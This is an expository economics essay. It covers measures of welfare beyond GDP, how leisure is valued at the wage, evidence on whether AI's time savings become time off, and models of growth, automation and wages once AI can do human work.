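The constant ū is the value of being alive, chosen so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million. Here θ is the weight on the burden of work, not the labour elasticity. Its value of 14.2 is the one at which American workers aged 25 to 55 would choose the hours they actually work, given their after-tax wages. Time not spent working includes housework but excludes eight hours of sleep a day.

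In 2005, the average American worked 877 hours a year and the average French person 535, counting children and retired people. That is 15.0% and 9.2% of waking time. Putting these shares into the formula gives a burden of 0.160 for Americans and 0.060 for the French, so the extra French leisure is worth about 10% of consumption. The full calculation gives less weight to later years of life, and the gain comes to 9%. The whole comparison runs as follows:

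| Step | Change | France as a percentage of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Income per person | | 67 |
| Smaller share of income consumed | −14% | 58 |
| More leisure | +9% | 63 |
| Longer lives | +17% | 73 |
| More equal consumption | +11% | 81 |
| More equal hours of work | +13% | 92 |

The last step comes from the assumption that the burden of work rises with the square of hours. If half the population works 2,000 hours a year and the other half doesn't work at all, the total burden is twice as large as if everyone worked 1,000. French hours are more evenly spread, so the French gain more from that than from working less. Together, the two add 23%.

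Jones and Klenow tested other values for their main assumptions. The typical gap between welfare and income across 13 countries is 35%. Raising the weight on leisure to match French choices leaves this gap unchanged, while raising curvature from 1 to 2, with an adjustment for very poor countries, widens it to 45%. The finding that income is a poor guide to any one country's welfare is therefore fairly secure, though the exact figure for France is less certain.

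Leisure contributed little to the growth of welfare in these countries. American welfare grew by 3.1% a year between 1984 and 2006, compared with 2.1% for income, and longer lives account for most of the difference. Hours worked per person rose, which reduced welfare growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Hours also rose in France, from 480 to 534. Jones and Klenow (2016) add in their online *Appendix for “Beyond GDP?”* that the method assumes people's leisure at each age will stay as it is in the survey year, so it handles periods of change badly.

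A simpler correction is to compare output per hour instead of output per person. People's Policy Project (2026), a think tank, objects that output per person assigns no value to time outside work. Using OECD figures, it shows that output per hour is only 7% lower in France than in the United States and 3% lower in Sweden, while Denmark and Germany are ahead. But output per hour has the opposite fault, because it leaves out the extra goods that longer hours produce. For example, a country where everyone worked one very productive hour a year would rank first but have almost nothing to consume.

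Recent research has mostly extended the parts of these measures that deal with length of life and inequality. *Beyond GDP and life expectancy* (Da Costa, 2025) compares the European Union with the United States using a measure that accounts for inequality in income and lifespan, and finds that the American lead shrinks or disappears. *Population and Welfare* (Adhami, Bils and colleagues, 2025) counts population growth as well as growth in consumption per person, and finds that 1% more people has been worth nearly as much as 3% more consumption per person. The ratio is high because of curvature in utility, since an extra life is worth a lot of goods when extra goods add little to each life. By the same reasoning, longer lives and free time become more valuable relative to goods as people get richer.

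### When the wage is the wrong price

Both the 1972 and the 2010 measures derive the value of leisure from wages. This works if people can choose their hours, since they then stop working when another hour's pay is worth exactly as much to them as another hour off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* notes that Ramsey assumed full employment at every date, and that economists gave his paper little attention during the Depression, when a quarter of workers in Europe and the United States had no job.

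The Depression also shows how measurement can go wrong. Between 1929 and 1935, net national product per person fell by 22%, yet the preferred version of Nordhaus and Tobin's measure shows actual welfare per person rising by 8%. They had anticipated part of the problem and gave no value to the hours unemployed people would normally have worked. But they still valued the rest of those people's free time at the going wage, and they counted shorter hours for everyone else as a gain of about six hours of leisure a week. Employers had probably cut many of those hours because of the slump. Giving no value to any of the unemployed's time lowers the 1935 figure by 10%, which turns the rise into a fall.

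An unemployed person who would take a job at the going wage values an hour of free time at less than that wage. Jones and Klenow's method has the same problem, because their utility function subtracts nothing for work when a person has no job, whether or not they wanted one. Some of the welfare gain they attribute to short French hours may therefore come from unemployment.

People with jobs often can't choose their hours either. Suppose a worker would like to work 30 hours a week, but the only jobs on offer are for 40. With a curvature of 1.75 and a labour elasticity of 0.5, he loses 2.9 times as much satisfaction by working the last hour of the week as he gains from its pay. If he instead wants 40 hours but can get only 30, an extra free hour is worth about a third of the wage to him. The errors from valuing free time at the wage may partly cancel in an average, but they matter when we want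 to know who would benefit from a shorter week.

Using wages to value leisure also makes the time of lower-paid people count for less. For 1965, Nordhaus and Tobin valued an hour of leisure at $2.61 for employed people, $1.57 for people keeping house and $0.89 for students. The figure for people keeping house was lower than for employed people because most were women, who were paid less. Nothing suggests that they enjoyed their leisure 40% less. These wages are also before tax, but a worker who takes an hour off loses only the after-tax pay, which is about 65% of the full wage at the American marginal rate of 35.3% that Jones and Klenow use.

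*Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet* (Hulten and Nakamura, 2018) extends growth theory to innovations that let consumers get more satisfaction from the same spending. A free game, for example, can make an evening more enjoyable without changing output or the player's wage. If people respond by working less, as in Rachel's model of free leisure products, a wage-based measure counts the extra hours off but misses the improvement in the hours they already had. The hours people spend on a product don't show how much they enjoy it either, especially when companies design it to hold their attention.

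The wage is least informative about the value of leisure for people who have stopped working. Nordhaus and Tobin valued retired people's time at $2.28 an hour, the wage of people over 65 who still had jobs. If a healthy retired woman could earn that much and chooses not to, her free time must be worth at least that much to her, and it could be worth far more. Her reservation wage, the lowest wage that would bring her back to work, would be a better guide, but nobody observes it while she stays at home. If she is too ill to work or can't find an employer, we can't infer the value of her time from the fact that she isn't working.

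This problem would become much larger if machines pushed wages down. Suppose wages fell by 90% and people who owned enough capital stopped working. If we valued their free time at the wage, it would appear to have lost 90% of its value, even if they enjoyed it as much as before. Jones and Klenow's method would still give it a value, because they set the burden of work using choices that Americans made in 2006. But that value is based on people who had jobs and for whom an hour off was a break from work. A life without paid work could be worth more or less than the formula implies, and we cannot tell which from the choices of people with jobs.

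## Whether time saved by AI becomes time off

Many workers now save time by using AI. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), a quarter of Americans who had used AI at work in the previous week said it had saved them less than an hour, 31% said one to two hours, and 30% said three hours or more. Most employees have agreed to work a fixed week, so finishing a task early doesn't usually let them go home. The growth models, however, assume that workers can choose to take such a gain as goods or as leisure.

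### Who decides what happens to the hour

Suppose a self-employed translator works 40 hours a week and translates ten documents at €100 each. An AI tool then cuts the time per document by a fifth. She can now do the same work in four days, or work five days and translate 12.5 documents. If the price stays at €100, her choice depends on whether the income effect or the substitution effect is larger.

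But her competitors have the tool too. If they go on working five days, they offer more translations than before and the price falls. Suppose it falls to €80:

| | Documents a week | Price | Weekly income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool, five days | 10 | €100 | €1,000 |
| With the tool, old price, five days | 12.5 | €100 | €1,250 |
| With the tool, old price, four days | 10 | €100 | €1,000 |
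| With the tool, new price, five days | 12.5 | €80 | €1,000 |
| With the tool, new price, four days | 10 | €80 | €800 |

At the new price of €80, taking Fridays off costs the translator a fifth of her income. She produces 25% more per hour, but an hour of work still earns her €25, so she has no more reason to shorten her week than before. Her customers have received the whole gain as cheaper translations. If they don't want 25% more translations at that price, some translators will also lose their work.

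For an employee, the outcome also depends on her manager. If he doesn't know about the tool, she can finish early and read the news. Once he knows, he can raise her target to 12.5 documents or dismiss a fifth of the staff. He could also give everyone Fridays off at full pay, but he is likely to do so only if good translators are hard to find and his firm has few competitors.

### Longer days in exposed occupations

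Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI and the Extended Workday*, look for these effects in the American Time Use Survey, in which each person records everything they did on one day. They use diaries from 2004 to 2023 and leave out the technology sector to study workers who use AI rather than those who develop it. The remaining 124,000 or so people, aged 16 to 65, averaged 35 hours of work and 55 hours of leisure a week. Leisure here includes any time beyond seven hours a day spent sleeping, eating and washing.

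The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimate how exposed each occupation is to it. They take the most-cited 1% of American AI patents, about 9,000, and have a GPT model score how closely each patent matches each occupation's tasks. They then rank the occupations by their total scores over five years. Operations research analysts and computer systems managers are near the top, while dancers, barbers and meat packers are at the bottom.

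Over the whole period, people in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure worked 2.25 hours a week more than those at the 25th, and had 1.55 hours less leisure. This might reflect other differences between the occupations, such as how ambitious their workers are. When Jiang and colleagues compare each occupation with its own past, the extra work falls to 1.15 hours a week.

Their most striking estimate comes from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, for which they measure an occupation's exposure by which of its tasks ChatGPT could help with. Between 2022 and 2023, weekly work in occupations at the 75th percentile of exposure rose by 3.75 hours relative to those at the 25th, and leisure fell by 3.85 hours. The increase in work is more than a tenth of the average working week, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.9 to 6.6 hours.

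Jiang and colleagues explain the longer hours with a model that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published in 1987. An employer can observe a worker's output but not their effort, and output also depends on luck. The employer therefore pays a fixed sum plus a share b of output. In a simple version of the model,

effort = b·m/c

b = m²/(m² + r·c·s²)

Here m is how much a unit of effort produces, c is how quickly effort becomes burdensome, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and s² measures how much luck blurs the link between effort and output. If all four equal 1, the worker receives half of any extra output and supplies half a unit of effort. AI can raise effort in two ways:

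- If it makes effort 20% more productive, the share rises to 0.59 and effort rises by 42%.
- If it monitors work more accurately and halves s², the share rises to two thirds and effort rises by a third.

The worker is no better off in either case, because the employer adjusts the fixed sum until the job is just good enough to keep them. This simple version has no income effect. Jiang and colleagues add one, so workers with enough bargaining power to keep part of the gain become richer and want more leisure.

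They find some support for all three channels. To test the productivity channel, they have the GPT model judge whether each patent helps people in an occupation or replaces them. People at the 75th percentile of net help work 2.8 more hours a week than people at the 25th, and their hourly pay is higher. If AI caused both differences, the substitution effect has been larger than the income effect, which is the opposite of the long-run pattern.

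The test of monitoring covers 65 occupations that people could do from home when the pandemic began. After 2020, weekly hours rose by 2.2 more in occupations at the 75th percentile of suitability for AI surveillance than in those at the 25th. Self-employed people, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such increase. That is a sensible check, but only a tenth of the people in the survey are self-employed, so a moderate effect among them would be hard to detect.

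Bargaining power also matters. Where employers have the most vacancies relative to their existing staff, the effect of helpful AI on hours is 2.9 hours smaller, a difference about as large as the average effect. The effect also tends to be smaller in industries where firms face less competition for customers, as in the translation example. Firms whose staff were more exposed to AI became more profitable, but their employees' job ratings on the website Glassdoor fell slightly.

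There is good reason to doubt that ChatGPT added nearly four hours to the average workweek in the more exposed occupations. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026) cites a Pew survey from July 2023 in which only 12% of employed Americans had ever used ChatGPT for work. If 30% of people in the more exposed occupations used it and nobody did in the others, each user would have had to work an extra 12.5 hours a week to produce the difference that Jiang and colleagues found. Employers might have started expecting more of non-users too, but it seems more likely that part of the change came from chance or from something else that affected office jobs in 2023, such as employers calling people back to the office.

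The survey also samples different people each year, so it can't show how one person's week changed after they started using AI. It also doesn't cover the much more capable tools that have appeared since 2023.

### Saved time at home

People also use AI for their own errands, where no employer decides what they do next. Blank and colleagues studied web browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They used a language model to sort 160,000 websites by purpose. "Productive" sites include search engines, shops, and education and job-hunting sites, while leisure sites include social media, games and streaming.

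Blank and colleagues use each household's browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to predict who would adopt it. Comparing users with non-users directly would be misleading because, for example, someone who has just lost their job may start using ChatGPT and also spend more time on job sites. Households that had spent more time in 2021 on sites used for tasks a chatbot can do were more likely to try ChatGPT later. Between 2022 and 2024, those households also increased their leisure browsing by more than similar households did, while the change in their productive browsing was no different.

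From this, Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT multiplied leisure browsing by about 4.5 and left productive browsing unchanged. To estimate how much more efficient productive tasks became, they use rainy days, when people spend more time online and their leisure browsing grows by a larger percentage than their productive browsing. Based on that pattern, a household whose leisure browsing grew 4.5-fold would normally have increased its productive browsing about 2.8-fold. Because productive browsing didn't increase, they conclude that people were getting the same things done in much less time, with an efficiency gain of 76% to 176% depending on the assumptions.

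The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The 4.5-fold increase has a margin of error from about 1.1-fold to 18-fold. The paper's equation also gives only a "scaled gain", the logarithm of the true gain multiplied by an unknown fraction. If that fraction is 0.32, as a value from earlier research implies, productive tasks would have become more than 20 times as efficient. A gain that large is hard to believe for ChatGPT in 2024, so something else may have drawn these households to leisure sites.

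It is also unclear whether ChatGPT freed up the time for the extra leisure browsing. Productive browsing didn't fall and total browsing more than tripled, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something outside the data, perhaps television, sleep or scrolling on a phone. The study doesn't cover phones or offline activity, and according to UCLA Anderson Review, Blank and colleagues advise against using it to draw conclusions about people's unpaid hours as a whole.

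There is better evidence that people use ChatGPT for chores. In the half-hours when people opened it, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, about 25 percentage points more than among similar people who never used it. The share of adopters' time spent on search engines fell, and the share spent on games rose.

Blank points out in SIEPR's *AI’s big productivity boost?* that the people in this study apparently didn't use the time they saved to learn anything new. In the Uzawa–Lucas model, that would matter only if leisure displaced study. There is no sign that it did, since the share of browsing on education sites didn't fall.

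Time saved by AI probably becomes time off more often at home than at work. A household has a limited number of bills to pay and holidays to plan, and nobody gives it more when it finishes. A business can often sell more if it produces more, and a manager usually has another task waiting. People can also keep all the time they save at home, while employees have already agreed to work the hours they save.

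Both results could be true of the same people. In the diaries that Jiang and colleagues study, people in more exposed occupations had less time for relaxing, socialising and travel, but about as much screen leisure. Someone could therefore have less leisure in total while spending more of it on the home computer. Nobody has yet measured both in the same households.

### What workers do with the time

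Danish data offer a more direct test because they show which workers use chatbots. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 people in late 2024 across 11 occupations exposed to AI, including teachers, accountants and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of hours and pay, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

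Two years after ChatGPT's release, hours and pay had changed no differently for Danish workers who used chatbots than for those who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects above 2%, or about 48 minutes in a 40-hour week. The result is the same for daily users and for workers whose employers encourage chatbot use. If ChatGPT had lengthened the American working week by a tenth, one would expect at least some increase in Denmark. But recorded hours can miss unpaid overtime and idle time at a desk, and Danish workers may have more say over their hours than Americans.

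An earlier version of the same research, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), puts the average time saved at 3%. If users had taken all of it as time off, their working hours would have fallen by more than is consistent with the data. 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% said they took more breaks or leisure.

AI also creates work that uses up some of the time it saves. Between 8% and 18% of Danish chatbot users had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, with the higher figures in workplaces where employers promoted chatbot use. About a third of the new tasks involved checking what the AI produced or whether people were using it properly. Even among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported extra work, mostly from dealing with their students' use of AI.

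In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) surveyed 5,512 workers in Korea in mid-2025 about how long each task took and how much they produced. People who had used AI in the previous week saved 3.8% of their working time on average, although about half saved almost nothing. Those who saved more time didn't produce more. Suh and Oh conclude that workers kept most of the gain as leisure on the job, by doing the same work with less effort. People who saved more time were also more satisfied, even when their output was the same.

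Their own figures support a weaker conclusion. The share of the working day that users spent on leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, well under half of the time they said they had saved. 36% of users said that their output had fallen, which raises doubts about how well people can judge their own output. Still, users may have underreported leisure, because slack at work is easy to overlook and Danish workers may be reluctant to admit it to the national statistics office.

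Reports from 2026 are mixed. In a Zoom survey described in Fortune (2026), 70% of workers said AI helps them step away from their screens, though Zoom sells AI tools and has an interest in that answer. In a University of California, Berkeley study described in another Fortune article (2026), workers filled their natural breaks with more prompting and took on a wider range of tasks.

Some groups now report saving much more time. In *AI at Work* (2026), a survey by the consultancy BCG of white-collar workers who regularly use AI, 52% said they save at least eight hours a week. The figure was 60% for leaders and 42% for frontline employees, who also said they get the least guidance on what to do with the time. Eight hours is a full working day, so if these answers are accurate, about half of the people surveyed could do their old jobs in four days a week.

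### Four-day weeks

Some employers have tried giving workers more time off, mostly without AI. Schawbel describes a trial organised by the nonprofit 4 Day Week Global, in which more than 900 people at 33 businesses worked 80% of their usual time for full pay. After six months, 97% of the workers wanted to continue and none of the companies planned to stop. Workers reported less burnout, and 13% said no amount of money would persuade them to return to five days. The businesses that supplied figures reported that revenue rose 8% during the trial and was 38% higher than in the same period a year earlier.

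To keep output the same when hours fall by a fifth, people must produce 25% more per hour. Some offices may have enough slack for that. When Microsoft Japan tried a four-day week, it also limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people, and reported a 40% rise in productivity. In Schawbel's 2018 survey of 3,000 employees, 45% thought they could finish their work in five hours a day if nobody interrupted them.

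But companies chose to join these trials. A manager who expects a four-day week to go badly won't volunteer, so we can't infer from the results what would happen in a hospital, or in a factory where machines set the pace. Revenue growth of 38% in a year is also unusual, and these companies might have grown even faster with a five-day week. Only some businesses supplied figures, and those with bad results had less reason to. The workers' enthusiasm is easy to explain, since their weekly pay stayed the same while their hours fell, which raised their hourly pay by 25%.

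The trials show that some firms can shorten the week without obvious harm, but not that AI will lead others to follow. At the 3% to 4% savings found in Denmark and Korea, AI frees 70 to 90 minutes of a 40-hour week, less than a fifth of a working day. Even a firm that produces 25% more per hour could keep its five-day week and sell the extra output.

Mark Dixon, who runs the office-space company IWG, doesn't expect most firms to turn the time saved by AI into time off. He told Fortune that businesses squeezed by rising costs can't afford to pay the same wages for fewer hours (cited in Schawbel). Jeff Bezos is more hopeful. He told Fox News that AI's productivity gains could let some people support their families on three days' work a week (cited in Jericho, 2026, *Productivity, New Technologies, Working Time*).

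Someone who now works five days could work three for the same income if hourly pay rose by two thirds. Jericho, an economist at the Australia Institute, reports that real hourly earnings in Australia have risen by 42% since 1991, while productivity has risen by 56%. At that rate, pay would take about 50 years to rise by two thirds, and a worker who then moved to three days could buy no more than today. If pay rose as fast as productivity has, it would take about 40 years. AI could shorten both periods considerably, but only to the extent that workers receive the gains from it.

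### Helping workers and replacing them

Nearly all of this evidence concerns AI that helps people do their jobs. Such AI makes an hour of work more productive, which gives employers a reason to want more hours, or at least not to cut them. Workers seem to have gained some slack and some more interesting tasks, but hardly any have a shorter work week.

AI that replaces people would free much more time, but it would distribute that time differently. Suppose AI takes over a fifth of a ten-person team's work, and the team has nothing else to do. If it does a fifth of each person's tasks, the manager can give all ten a four-day week. If it does all of two people's jobs, the manager can share out the free time only by training those two to do some of the other eight's work. Dismissing the two is simpler and saves their wages.

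Jericho thinks investors are paying for AI to replace workers, because he believes that assisting existing employees could never justify the current spending on AI. In Denmark, workplaces that encouraged chatbots had not cut jobs by the end of 2024 compared with those that didn't. More recent surveys show AI taking over larger pieces of work, though Epoch AI, a research group, finds that it still rarely does most or all of a task. When it does, people say they save time on 53% of tasks, compared with 37% when it only assists.

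In the same survey, 20% of respondents said AI now handles at least one task they used to pass to a colleague or contractor. In such cases, the respondent may save no time. The colleague or contractor gains the free time instead, and the contractor also loses the pay for that work.

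## Growth and wages when machines can do human work

A client who uses AI to do a contractor's task no longer depends on the contractor's hours. If AI could do every kind of work, the whole economy would likewise no longer depend on people's working hours, and people could take much more leisure without giving up much output.

Working less would reduce output a lot today because labor and machines make each other more productive. In a Cobb–Douglas production function with a capital share of one third, halving everyone's hours cuts output by 37% at first, and an economy growing by 2% a year takes 23 years to make up that loss. If output is instead the sum of what compute produces and what people produce, and people produce 1% of it, halving their hours cuts output by only 0.5%. An economy growing by 10% a year makes that up in less than three weeks. If people save a constant share of their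 income, they also end up with slightly less compute than they would have had, so output stays about 0.5% below its old path but grows at the same rate.

### From people to compute

Restrepo explains how an economy could move from multiplying its inputs to adding them. He divides all work into tasks. The economy completes this much of task i:

X_i = L_i + Q_i/κ_i

L_i is the hours people spend on task i, Q_i is the compute used on it, and κ_i is the compute needed to replace one hour of human work. If computers can't do the task, κ_i is infinite.

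In this model, AGI means that κ_i is finite for every task, though it may be so high that using AI isn't worthwhile. This includes physical work, because Restrepo assumes that computers can control whatever hardware it requires. For care and therapy, he assumes that a finite amount of compute, though perhaps a very large one, can make up for a machine's lack of a human touch. That is debatable, since a patient may want human company for its own sake. He also assumes that compute grows without limit.

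Some tasks are bottlenecks, meaning output can keep growing only if they expand or become ever more valuable. Restrepo's examples include producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Other work is supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing without more of it. He suggests hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics as examples.

Compute is eventually used for every bottleneck task. Suppose only people produced energy and compute did everything else. The number of people is fixed, so the energy supply would stop growing, and an extra unit of energy would become more and more valuable. Compute would keep growing, but an extra unit of it would add no more to other tasks than before. At some point it would be worth moving compute into energy, however high κ_i was. People might still produce energy, but the economy would no longer depend on them for it.

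A small example shows what this does to output and wages. An economy has 100 hours of work, and each unit of its only product takes an hour of design and an hour of assembly. Replacing an hour of design takes one unit of compute, and replacing an hour of assembly takes four. Once compute can do both, people should all assemble, because each hour then saves four units of compute. Making a product entirely by machine takes five units, so

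output = (compute + 4 × hours)/5

| What compute can do | Compute | Output | Hourly wage | Labour share | Loss if everyone halves their hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| Design only | 39,600 | 100 | 1 | 100% | 50% |
| Design and assembly | 600 | 200 | 0.8 | 40% | 20% |
| Design and assembly | 39,600 | 8,000 | 0.8 | 1% | 0.5% |

As long as compute can only design products, people do all the assembly, and output cannot exceed 100 however much compute is added. An hour of human work is as valuable as ever. Once compute can also assemble, output grows linearly with compute. The wage stays at 0.8 because an hour of assembly always saves four of the five units of compute that a product takes.

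Restrepo proves the same for any number of tasks and any production function in which doubling all inputs doubles output. In the long run, each worker earns at most the value of the compute needed to replace them in the hardest-to-automate task they can do. Because compute keeps growing but this ceiling does not, labour's share of income falls to zero. The ceiling also applies to supplementary work, because a job is left unautomated only when so many people can do it that the wage is already below the cost of the compute.

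The path to this point depends on whether compute or good algorithms are scarce. If AI can already do a task but compute is expensive, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and firms are waiting for better algorithms, wages can change abruptly. In the example, the wage doubles when compute becomes able to do design work and falls by a fifth when it becomes able to do assembly. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, contrasts radiologists, who are more numerous and better paid than in 2016 although AI can read scans, with Uber drivers, whose whole job a self-driving car can do.

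*AI and Scale* (2026) accounts for the fixed cost of training an AI system, which large firms can spread over more work. For computer vision, it projects that 23% of American firms, with 60% of employment, will automate by 2035. In the model, labour's share of income falls at first and later recovers.

### Research without researchers

As long as research needs people, a steadily shrinking working week slows invention, as it does in Rachel's model of free entertainment. The fastest rate at which technology can keep growing is the growth rate of research effort divided by β, a number that measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

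Restrepo lets compute do research as well. Once it can do every scientific bottleneck task, research effort grows with compute instead of population:

growth of technology = growth of compute/β

growth of output = growth of compute × (1 + 1/β)

Let β be 3, in line with one estimate for the American economy. When people do the research, population growth of 1% a year improves technology by only 0.33% a year. If compute does the research instead and grows by 9% a year, technology improves by 3% a year and output grows by 12%. Scientists can then take more time off without affecting the long-run growth rate. If utility is logarithmic and people discount the future at 2% a year, the best share of compute to devote to science is about a fifth, according to Restrepo's formula.

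Growth doesn't explode in this model because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given. In reality, a richer economy can buy more compute. Trammell and Korinek include this feedback, and their results depend on which activities AI automates. In the first case, AI automates research but people remain essential to production. Growth feeds on itself only if 1% more research effort eventually improves technology by more than 1%. The estimates they collect put this improvement at about 0.33% for the whole economy, or 0.6% after allowing for a decline in researchers' average ability, but at about 5% for semiconductors and above 1% for software.

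If AI automates production too, machines build more machines and improve them. In most cases Trammell and Korinek examine, growth then keeps accelerating until natural resources hold it back. Their main doubt about automated research is that inventors may learn mostly from what happens in factories, shops and hospitals. Even millions of artificial researchers would then have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce new information.

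### Why growth accelerates late

Restrepo leaves open how long the transition takes. Jones and Tonetti (2026) simulate it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* In their model every task is essential, and doing more of one hardly makes up for doing less of another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call weak links, limit how much the others can add to output. They set the elasticity of substitution ε, which measures how well tasks can replace each other, at 0.3.

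Suppose machines provide unlimited quantities of some tasks, which used to account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(ε/(1−ε))

Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%. Unlimited cognitive work, estimated at a third of output, would raise output by a little under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a similar calculation by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and output rises by 19%.

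These figures are low partly because "nothing else changes" means that the people who used to do the cognitive work now do nothing. Measured by pay, they supplied half of all labour. If they moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, output would rise by 48% under the same production function, even without new investment. Society could therefore have 19% more output with half the work, but total output would be about a fifth lower than if everyone kept working.

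The formula also explains the timing:

| Share of costs that machines take over | Output, as a multiple of before |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 |
| 75% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 7.2 |
| 99.9% | 19 |
| 100% | unlimited |

Each time machines take over half of the remaining work, output rises by about 35%. The first of these steps covers half the economy and the seventh less than 1% of it, so most of the gain comes when little work is left to automate. The simulations add a loop in which new ideas improve machines, firms automate more tasks, including research, and that research produces more ideas. The loop is weak at first because people, who improve slowly, still do essential parts of the work.

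Jones and Tonetti base the simulations on American history since 1950. They estimate that machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, and that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in technology would have been lost. Jones and Tonetti obtained the automation figures by asking ChatGPT to classify tasks decade by decade, a method they call a "heroic measurement". The results depend heavily on these figures. If the true rate of automation was half as high, the lower bound on machines' advantage falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

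The evidence for weak links themselves is better. Most studies find that capital and labour are poor substitutes for each other. Computers' share of American business income has also fallen, from about 4.3% in 2000 to about 3.0%, although computing power has grown enormously. When something becomes abundant and its share of income falls, other things must be limiting output.

The simulations cover three possible futures at two speeds. The slow version continues the historical pattern for the whole economy, while the fast one lets every machine improve as quickly as those in the computer industry:

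| Future | Capital share in the long run | Growth at the slow speed | Growth at the fast speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 100% | 2.5% a year by 2075, explosive much later | Explosive before 2060 |
| Baseline: human tasks dwindle but never quite vanish | A little over a third | 2.5% by 2075, eventually 19% | Over 6% by 2030, almost 10% by 2040, explosive by about 2060 |
| Incomplete automation: 3% of tasks stay human | 0% | 2.5% by 2075, eventually 0.5% | Rises at first, eventually 0.5% |

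At the slow speed, the three futures look the same for about 75 years. When growth reaches 2.5%, income per person is only 13% higher than it would have been under steady growth. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde summarises an earlier version in which full automation leads to infinite income after about two centuries.

The figures for the distant future are sensitive to Φ, the strength of the loop between ideas and automation. In the slow baseline, long-run growth equals population growth times Φ/(1−Φ). At the estimated Φ of 0.95 and with population growing by 1% a year, output grows by 19% a year. At 0.90 it would grow by 9%, and at 1 or above growth would explode. Nobody can measure Φ accurately enough to tell these cases apart. Jones's slides from May 2026 already have higher figures for the fast version, with growth reaching 4.7%, 7.3% and then 13%.

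In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor dates the 13% to 2040 and expects at least 30% by then. The disagreement is almost entirely about robots. Bayesian Investor thinks general-purpose robots will match a typical human worker by around 2030, after which the weak links will be things like energy. The historical trend can't settle the disagreement because it comes from machines that each did a few tasks, whereas a robot that could learn any job would automate the easy and the hard tasks at about the same time. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) also traces the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

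### One task that only people can do

In the future with incomplete automation, machines become so plentiful that output depends only on how many hours people spend on the few remaining human tasks and how well they do them. Halving those hours would cut output by 50%, compared with 37% today. Almost all income goes to workers, but income per person grows by only 0.5% a year.

Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that humans may keep doing for decades include looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. Their equation treats every task as essential, so it cannot represent work that people value but could do without. In Restrepo's terms, sport is probably supplementary. An economy can keep growing with a fixed number of football matches, and it would lose little if footballers took more time off. Rewiring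 buildings is different because an economy that keeps growing needs more and more of it.

People might also invent new tasks that machines can't do. Trammell and Korinek accept that this has happened throughout industrial history, and that forecasts of full automation based on today's tasks may therefore be too early. But they argue that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, and that machines with all of those abilities can do the new tasks too.

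### Whether wages fall

In Ray and Mookherjee's model, wages can rise even while labour's share of income falls to zero. Restrepo proves the stronger result that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it if labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. If a small group of workers with a typical mix of skills moved to a zone without AI and produced things in the old way, they would produce as much per person as people did before AGI. If they earned less than this in the AGI economy, moving them would raise total output. A competitive economy already arranges its work so that no such move can raise output, so their wages can't be lower than before.

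In the design-and-assembly example, the wage equals the larger of the two compute requirements divided by their sum. With requirements of 4 and 1, the wage is 0.8. If better algorithms cut both requirements to 0.1, the wage is 0.5, which is what people earned before AI. It can't fall below 0.5, because the larger of two numbers is always at least half their sum.

The result concerns the total, so people with some skills can lose a lot while others gain. It fails if the no-AI zone needs something that AI also needs. If the example economy has 1,000 plots of land and each product takes up one plot, then once there is enough compute to fill the plots, another hour of work adds nothing and the wage falls to zero. Restrepo acknowledges this problem but replies that AI would also help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and land rents together would still be higher than before.

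Barnett (2025) bases his argument in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* on such limits. Before the Industrial Revolution, populations grew faster than farming improved, and scarce land kept wages close to what people needed to survive. AGI would add workers much faster than any population ever grew. In the past, wages stopped falling when people could no longer feed their families. An AI worker needs only electricity and hardware, so wages could fall below what keeps a person alive. He puts the chance of this at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years. People could still live well on dividends or benefits.

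How far scarce land lowers wages depends on how easily other things can replace it. Suppose land receives 5% of income, AGI multiplies the effective amounts of labour and capital by 100, and technology doesn't change:

| Elasticity of substitution between land and everything else | Land's share of income afterwards | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | −97% |

With an elasticity of 1, a 26% improvement in technology would be enough to restore wages. With an elasticity of 0.5, it would take a 35-fold improvement or ways to use less land.

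Current evidence is closer to the milder case. According to Trammell and Korinek, natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and their share isn't noticeably rising. Human energy use is also less than one five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth. But the resource share has probably stayed low only because inventors kept finding more efficient ways to use resources. Energy is hard to replace in the short run and easier over decades, so a very fast expansion of AI could lower wages for a time even if a slow one would not.

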